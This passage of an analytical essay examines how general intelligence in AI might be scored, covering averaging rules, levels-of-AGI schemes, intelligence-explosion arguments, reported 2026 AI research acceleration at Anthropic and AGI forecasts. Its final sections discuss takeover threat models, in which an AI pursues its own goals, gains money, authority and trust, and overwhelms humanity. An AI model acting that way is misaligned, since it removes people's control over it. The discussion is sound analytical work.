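The number p controls how much a low score reduces the average. When p is 1, the average is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, it is the *harmonic mean*, n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

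Suppose one mind has scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10, and another scores 65 on everything.

| Rule | Uneven mind | Even mind |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 65 |
| Harmonic mean | 30 | 65 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 65 |

The uneven mind is ahead on the arithmetic mean and behind on the other three. The tasks and their weights stay the same, so only the change in averaging method reverses the ranking.

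Each rule sets a different rate of exchange between abilities. On the arithmetic mean, a point in one ability is always worth a point in another. On the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. At the uneven mind's present scores, one more point in its weak ability is therefore worth about nine in a strong one. On the harmonic mean it is worth about 81, and raising all three strong abilities to 100 would lift the mean only from 30 to 31. If the composite is simply the lowest score, strength in other abilities can't make up for a weakness. A designer chooses these rates, whereas conservation of energy fixes the rate at which a gearbox exchanges torque for speed.

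Horsepower is proportional to torque multiplied by speed, so it ranks engines in the same order as the geometric mean of the two. That is no reason to prefer the geometric mean for minds. A gearbox can trade torque for speed while keeping their product nearly constant, but nobody has found a comparable way to trade one mental ability for another.

The right rule depends on the work. Suppose each score is the percentage chance of success at a job that needs that ability. If four customers each bring one job, each needing a different ability, the uneven mind completes 2.8 jobs on average and the even mind 2.6, so the arithmetic mean ranks them correctly. If the four jobs are stages of a single project that fails when any stage fails, the uneven mind's chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7 per cent. The even mind's is 0.65^4, or about 18 per cent, so the geometric mean ranks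 them correctly. A general score has to cover both kinds of work, so no single rule will always be right.

### GPT-5 on the stricter averages

Fourati averaged the ten abilities in several ways, starting from a GPT-5 total one point higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues now publish.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
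| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

The last row is Fourati's own measure. It is the area under the curve of scores from p = −1 to p = 1, divided by the width of that range. Fourati wanted a score that neither hides a serious weakness, as the arithmetic mean does, nor falls to zero because of one, as the harmonic mean does. Fourati still had to choose −1 and 1 as the ends of the range.

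The results also depend on how Fourati treats a zero. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make GPT-5's mean 0 instead of 16. To prevent this, Fourati counts a zero as a millionth of full marks. If a zero counted as a hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39, and its area score would be about 36 instead of 24. Fourati suggests that this minimum represents the smallest competence a test can detect, but a memory test with a few dozen questions can't detect anything near a millionth.

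The floor also exaggerates small improvements. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for storing memories and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would be 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. It is hard to believe that this one change would more than triple the successor's general intelligence, even though being able to remember something from yesterday would make it much more useful.

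Fourati thinks even 24 is too high, because adding up points also hides weaknesses within each ability. A weighted geometric mean of the reasoning tests lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 per cent to 19. It is hard to say where this argument should stop, because testers can divide any ability into smaller ones. Every mind will eventually score zero on some of them, so finer divisions lower everyone's score.

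Fourati supports the area score by comparing it with results on other tests. GPT-5 scored about 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, which is closer to its area score of 24 than to 58. GPT-4 scored 6 per cent on another hard set of questions, close to its area score of 7. This is weak evidence, because the designers of those tests could have made them easier, and the percentages would then have matched a more generous average.

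Hendrycks and colleagues offer some evidence about how far one ability can replace another in machines. They describe how developers use a very large working memory, which can hold a whole program's code, in place of long-term memory, and connect models to search engines because the models recall facts unreliably. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect the large working memory to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another on short tasks but not on long ones, which fits neither the arithmetic mean nor the rule that the lowest score decides.

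### Keeping performance and breadth apart

A designer can avoid some of these choices by not reducing everything to one number. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *levels of AGI*, which grade a system's performance and record separately whether it is narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the thresholds. An "emerging" system does at least as well as an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

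On this scheme, AlphaGo was a virtuoso narrow AI and early chatbots were emerging AGI. An average would have to rank one above the other, while the levels show that AlphaGo was much better at one thing and the chatbots could do many more things.

Breadth had only two values, though, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaced them with several grades. An agent reaches the fourth, for example, if it can work successfully in most human cognitive domains. Counting domains brings back the problem of deciding what one domain is, but it distinguishes a system that does two things from one that does two hundred.

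Google DeepMind has since moved further from a single score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties and propose to give a system a percentile for each among a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They don't combine the ten percentiles into a total. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the basic faculties together.

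Burnell and colleagues' list differs considerably from the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, although both have ten items and draw on research into human minds. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as one of their ten faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues give understanding other people's mental states 2 points out of 100 and spread other social skills across knowledge and vision. They also give speed 10 points, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware.

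Beating the median person at all ten faculties is also a demanding standard. If people's scores on the ten followed a normal distribution and correlated at 0.5, only about one in eleven people would be above the median on every one. A system with that profile would therefore be more evenly capable than most people.

Publishing a profile doesn't remove the need to average either. Burnell and colleagues still have to combine results from many tasks into one score for memory and another for reasoning, and they say there are many ways to do it. Percentiles also stop being informative once a system outscores everyone in the sample, which is where superintelligence would begin.

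*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to define that region. Its highest level, superintelligence, requires a system to beat teams of human experts by a statistically significant margin in every family of tasks, and to keep improving itself. The margin is the system's average lead divided by the uncertainty in that lead. Requiring a lead in every family avoids averaging across families, but a statistically significant lead can be small. Suppose the system leads by an average of 1 point, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10. If the threshold is 2, the system fails with 100 tasks, where its margin is 1, but passes with 400, where its margin is 2. To capture Bostrom's "greatly", the scale would also need a minimum size for the lead.

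### Whether the choice is a value judgement

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such choices are partly ethical and political. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, which both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so whoever chooses the test's tasks is also deciding which behaviour is worth having.

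Their examples include OpenAI's definition of AGI by economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, but the levels of AGI exclude physical tasks. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. The models were then poor at arithmetic and at keeping to the facts, so the claim implied that those abilities were less important.

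A designer could reply that they offer a score only as a common language for comparing systems, without claiming to have found the true meaning of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this reply seriously but doubt that anyone keeps to this limited claim. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but these aims may need different tests. For example, a regulator worried about cyberattacks would give hacking a lot of weight, while a school choosing a tutor would give it none.

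The economist Blair Fix objects on different grounds in his essay published by Economics from the Top Down. He argues that nobody can complete a measure of general intelligence because there is always another task to add, just as anyone can lengthen the longest sentence by adding "and then". He also simulated people taking up to 10,000 tasks. As he averaged more tasks, people differed less, until their intelligence was almost equal, even when each task correlated at 0.99 with the next. He concluded that differences in people's general intelligence result from how the tester measures it.

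His simulation supports this less well than he thinks. In it, the correlation between two tasks falls with the distance between them, and tasks 500 places apart are almost unrelated, since 0.99^500 is about 0.007. Real mental tests nearly all correlate positively with one another. If every pair correlated at 0.5, the spread of people's averages would never fall below about 71 per cent of the spread on a single task, however many tasks the tester added. Fix's point about incompleteness is sound, but an incomplete list can still give stable results if scores on the missing tasks would mostly correlate with scores on the listed ones.

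In a comment below the essay, Fix writes that he would have no problem with IQ tests if people treated them as an arbitrary measure of ability, like any other test. People rely on other composites with the same weakness. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and telephones, and its result depends on the weight given to each. Suppose food prices rise by 10 per cent and electronics prices fall by 10 per cent. A household that spends 70 per cent of its money on food and the rest on electronics faces a rise of 4 per cent, while a household with the opposite split sees a fall of 4 per cent. People still treat inflation as meaningful. Statisticians base the weights on what households buy, and they replace goods that people have stopped buying.

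AI indices change their contents in a similar way. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced three of the ten tests in its index because the top models had largely mastered them. But a price index has two advantages over a score for intelligence. Everything in it already has a price in the same currency, and household spending provides the weights, so statisticians don't have to invent them. An employer could get a sensible measure of an AI's usefulness to it by weighting the AI's abilities by the hours its staff spend using each one. But there is no similar record of how much each ability contributes to intelligence in general.

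A test designer can also combine these rules. A fire brigade might require every recruit to carry a hose upstairs, climb a ladder and run a mile within set limits, and then rank those who pass by their total points. A fast run wouldn't make up for failing the ladder climb, but it would improve the ranking of a recruit who passed every test. The brigade can justify its pass marks by what firefighters have to do at fires. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets something like pass marks but includes no points system for ranking the systems that meet them.

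## What arguments about an intelligence explosion and forecasts need from a single scale

I. J. Good expected machine designers to keep building better ones, which would lead to what people call an *intelligence explosion*. Most of the argument doesn't need intelligence to be a single number, though people often picture the explosion as one number rising faster and faster.

| Premise | Reading of the comparison it needs |
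|---|---|
| 1. Machines can do the work of designing AI systems. | Functional |
| 2. Some machine will do this work better than the people who do it now. | Functional |
| 3. Each better designer builds a still better one, and the gains don't die away. | Scalar, but only for ability at AI design |
| 4. The same improvements make machines far better than people in virtually every other domain. | Causal, unless developers improve each domain separately |
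| 5. One project gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up. | None, though the causal reading makes it more plausible |

One can accept these arguments and forecasts without being able to rank a squirrel against an octopus. But the step from a machine that is good at AI research to one that is good at everything assumes that abilities improve together.

### Hanson's many modules

In 2014, after reading Bostrom's book, Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, doubted that there would be a *local explosion*, in which a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes from being weaker than one person to being able to take over the world in only weeks. He does accept that machines will eventually be better than people at almost every mental task.

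Hanson treats intelligence as just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. A brain does each task by combining many *modules*, specialised parts that evolution has refined. Because most tasks use many modules, people's scores would have a general factor even if the modules varied independently, as in Thomson's model. Programmers also combine modules, and much of their progress consists of making new modules that resemble old ones but work in slightly different settings.

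A system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To become a much better inventor across that range, it would need much better versions of thousands of them. Hanson thinks this would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. In his view, "there's no one place to improve" intelligence, because the word is only a name for being good at many tasks by using many good modules.

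Hanson doesn't think feedback makes a local explosion plausible. Better software helps people write better software, but it also helps programmers at other projects. A project can keep its inventions secret to stop rivals from building on them, but it then gives up the income from selling them. Hanson imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal, and who might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to make the whole town bow to him. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places.

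Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage from it that gives fifteen reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. Hanson argued, for example, that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research, that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and that people beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited were less conclusive than his brisk claims suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

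Hanson's objection is compatible with the scalar reading, since his average is itself a number, but he denies the causal reading. His argument is weakest where he infers from the existence of many modules that many separate improvements are needed, because a single process might produce all the modules.

### Alexander's steroids

Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten provides a candidate for that process. He relies on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that adding computing power and training data works better than building experts' understanding into a program. If a language model contains thousands of modules, it acquired them in training, and a bigger network trained on more data would probably have better versions of most of them.

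So it does seem possible to improve many abilities in one place, but doing so is expensive. Hanson's remark that software progress follows hardware fits the history of language models quite well, and the companies that can buy the most hardware are large and well funded. Alexander's evidence therefore supports the idea that abilities improve together, but it also makes an intelligence explosion from a lone project in a basement less plausible.

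To show that an intelligence explosion is at least a coherent idea, Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still. Only the ability to open the lid has to pass a threshold, so weak legs wouldn't matter and the argument needs no general measure of strength.

The example also includes a common cause, because steroids strengthen all the muscles. If the box contained a better lid-opener instead, its owner would become very good at opening boxes but no better at carrying furniture. Likewise, an AI that improved only its own programming ability would become no better at other tasks.

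An intelligence explosion needs a series of boosts, and each box gives only one. Suppose the first box adds 10 kilograms to what a person can lift, and each later box adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never exceeds 20 kilograms, however many boxes the person opens. If each box adds more than the last, the gains have no such limit, provided that the difficulty of opening the lids doesn't grow even faster. Alexander's historical examples include writing, which let people leave one another something like training data, and iodine supplements, which raised the IQ of whole populations by a few points. Writing led to many further gains, but a population that already gets enough iodine gains nothing from more. Alexander argues only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea and doesn't claim that one will happen.

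### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible reason for the change. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. In September, it still found no sustained doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic then estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

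The September finding stood for about six weeks. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and reported on 5 November. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

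METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, mostly to AI helping human researchers, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It did not think AI on its own could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

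Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several good reasons METR gave to be careful with the figure of 1.9. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who looked only at released models could see a single jump rather than a faster trend.

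The figure also assumes that equal steps on the index are equal amounts of progress. Suppose scores rose from 100 to 130 in two years and from 130 to 160 in one. Scores rose twice as fast in the second period, but if those 30 points represented half as much progress as the first 30, progress did not speed up. METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, so whether equal steps are equal progress again depends on the assumed curve.

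Hanson's picture of many necessary parts helps explain what happened inside Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but research did not become eight times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the new constraint. This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, the principle that speeding up one part of a job soon leaves the other parts taking most of the time. If programming takes 50 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it eight times faster, the project still takes about 56 days, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed. Thomas Kwa of METR has made a similar argument about Anthropic's figures, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

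Cotra works in the other direction, starting from the doubled pace and calculating how much faster researchers must be working. She treats capability as the product of training computation and *compute multipliers*, which are methods that get more out of each unit of computation. If the two used to contribute equally to growth, and computation keeps growing as before, the multipliers must grow three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times. She then assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner.

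Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about twelve times in informal polls, but METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence. Cotra's result also depends heavily on her assumptions. If labour mattered more than experiments, a smaller increase in labour would be enough.

On balance, the evidence favours Alexander on feedback, since AI that helps with research seems to have sped up the research that produces better AI, despite the bottlenecks. The evidence doesn't settle Hanson's question of whether one project can get far ahead of the rest of the world, because METR examined only Anthropic. The top place on Epoch AI's general index passed from OpenAI in September to Anthropic in November, so no company had yet pulled far ahead of the others.

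The evidence is weakest on whether all abilities improve together. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's estimate concerns "well specified tasks". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also includes wisdom and social skills, and a doubled pace on tasks with clear answers is little evidence of progress in either.

### Fodor's three conceptions

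James Fodor accuses Bostrom of switching between three conceptions of intelligence in *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

Fodor argues that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on switching between two meanings of intelligence, a collection of abilities and a quantity on a single scale. Bostrom can use the first to say that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI, because designing AI is one of the tasks people do. But to say that its intelligence then grows exponentially, he needs a quantity whose growth depends on its own size, and Fodor thinks a collection of different abilities doesn't provide one. A machine with a high score on a single scale might pass IQ tests but be useless at building AI.

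Fodor finds another switch in Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He finds this believable for a machine that is merely good at planning, but extraordinarily unlikely for one that is also good at everything else people do with their minds, such as reflecting on moral dilemmas and questioning their own desires.

Suppose intelligence is a profile of human abilities, as in the first conception. A reader of Fodor's essay replied that the single quantity is irrelevant because an AI could improve several abilities at once. A simple mathematical example supports this reply. Suppose a machine has two abilities, programming and planning experiments, and each grows at a rate equal to the current level of the other. If programming starts at 1.5 and planning at 0.5, both reach about 20 after three units of time and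 then grow exponentially together. They don't need a common ingredient to do this, just as mutualism can explain why children's abilities correlate without one.

Fodor answered that the argument becomes much weaker with several quantities, and he is partly right. If planning can't improve and stays at 0.5, programming reaches only 3 in the same time and grows linearly. Every ability essential to the research has to improve or be replaced. The argument therefore still works if the profile is held fixed, but its defenders can't derive exponential growth from the definition. They have to show that no essential ability stops improving. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the coming year, which is relevant evidence, although METR had little confidence in this finding.

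The charge about goals seems weaker. The reader also replied that people can understand literature and moral philosophy deeply and still want terrible things. A machine could write an excellent essay on the good life without being moved by it, and on the functional reading we would judge its intelligence by the essay. In any case, the explosion doesn't depend on which goals the machine has.

### Intelligence and power

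In a conversation, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

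Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Physicists don't run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Britain as a whole grew powerful partly because it had many people like Trevithick. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commercial competition, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

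His definition is very close to Legg and Hutter's, but theirs doesn't lead to this result. They put every agent in the same environments, so a president's office, army and staff count as part of the environment rather than of the president. The fair comparison is between what two people would achieve in the same office.

The example shows a gap in arguments that go from superintelligence to control of the world. A machine could be better than anyone at science and persuasion and still lack money, legal authority and people's trust. It might acquire all three, and would have a good chance if it were far better than people at persuasion and business. But whether it succeeded would also depend on how the world responded, which no score for the machine's intelligence could establish.

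### How definitions move the forecasts

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The dates below come from the list of AGI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, as of July 2026, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). *Superforecasters* are people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate.

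| Who | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Institute's experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates come from largely the same crowd, so most of the four-year gap between them is due to the definition. The superforecasters and the experts differ by three years on the same question, so that gap comes from the forecasters. The 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 reflects both differences, and nobody can separate their effects without asking one group both questions.

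The condition "if before 2100" also makes the institute's dates earlier than those of an unconditional forecast. The experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that such AI would arrive by 2100. Their 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2050 under that condition is therefore roughly 40 per cent without it, so the date by which they consider such AI more likely than not is after 2050.

The word "every" in the institute's definition can add many years to a forecast, and how many depends on whether abilities improve together. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and a forecaster gives AI a 95 per cent chance of mastering each by 2040. If one ingredient determines success in all of them, AI will master all or none, and the chance of mastering every occupation is still 95 per cent. If success in each occupation is independent of the others, the chance of mastering every one is 0.95^100, or about 0.6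 per cent. So someone who accepts the causal reading should forecast similar dates for AI that masters *most* occupations and AI that masters *every* one, while someone who rejects it should forecast dates far apart.

All the dates in the table are older than METR's November report, which Mowshowitz says led many people to expect AI sooner. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, which would mean late 2027. That date comes from one forecaster with her own model, so comparing it with 2050 again mixes differences between definitions with differences between forecasters.

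Extrapolating an index is less informative than it looks. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about 19 points a year. Two more years at that pace would add 38 points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 where Fable 5.2 scores 50 per cent, the formula gives a testable prediction that a model 38 points higher would score 95 per cent.

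But no number on the index marks superintelligence, because the scale has no fixed point tied to human ability. The index also can't predict performance on work that no benchmark resembles, such as running a hospital for a year. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing benchmarks are insufficient even for forecasting how far AI will automate AI research, and that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

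### Milestones instead of a scale

Some forecasters avoid the index by predicting *milestones*, which are particular things an AI can do. One is an automated coder, a system that could take over all of an AI company's programming. Another is "recursive self-improvement", Anthropic's term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote in June that "We are not there yet". Milestones like these don't require weights or a list of every human ability. They also concern the work that feeds back into AI progress, which matters more to the explosion argument than poetry or chess does.

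But the milestones don't have to come in a fixed order. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. By November this seemed to be happening, as Anthropic had declared its acceleration threshold met while people still directed the research. Someone watching only for a machine that could replace the researchers would have missed the change.

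Anthropic's threshold also reintroduces the single scale, because somebody has to measure capabilities to decide whether they are improving twice as fast. METR did so with an index. An automated coder is easier to recognise without an index, because a company can see whether it still needs programmers.

Yudkowsky and Soares also try to do without a scale. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from *If Anyone Builds It*, they call an AI *superhuman* if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, even if top humans still beat it at a few tasks. They call it *superintelligent* if no person or group can compete with it in any practically important domain, which is close to dominance. They say their argument for danger depends on AI gaining whatever lets humans but not chimpanzees build rockets, surpassing humans,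 and stubbornly pursuing its own goals, and that it requires no complex theory of intelligence.

These claims don't need a number that ranks all minds. But "whatever lets humans build rockets" might be one factor or a hundred, and the number of factors could affect how soon and how suddenly machines acquire it.

People have begun to use the word "superintelligence" more loosely. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, noticed it being applied to systems that are excellent at some coding tasks and still unreliable elsewhere. He doubted that anyone could stop this and proposed *overwhelming superintelligence* for what worries him most, an AI so far ahead that humanity would have to change fundamentally to keep up. He deliberately chose a clumsy phrase so that people would not be tempted to use it for anything else.

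One reader objected that whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as on the AI. A machine that could overwhelm a world with poor computer security could be manageable in one that had prepared for it. Another reader preferred the term "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly and doesn't imply that the machine must be in a different class of intelligence. That term seems better for discussing danger, since people have seized power without being much cleverer than those around them. But it can't replace "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense, because a machine might be able to take over while being worse than people in many domains.
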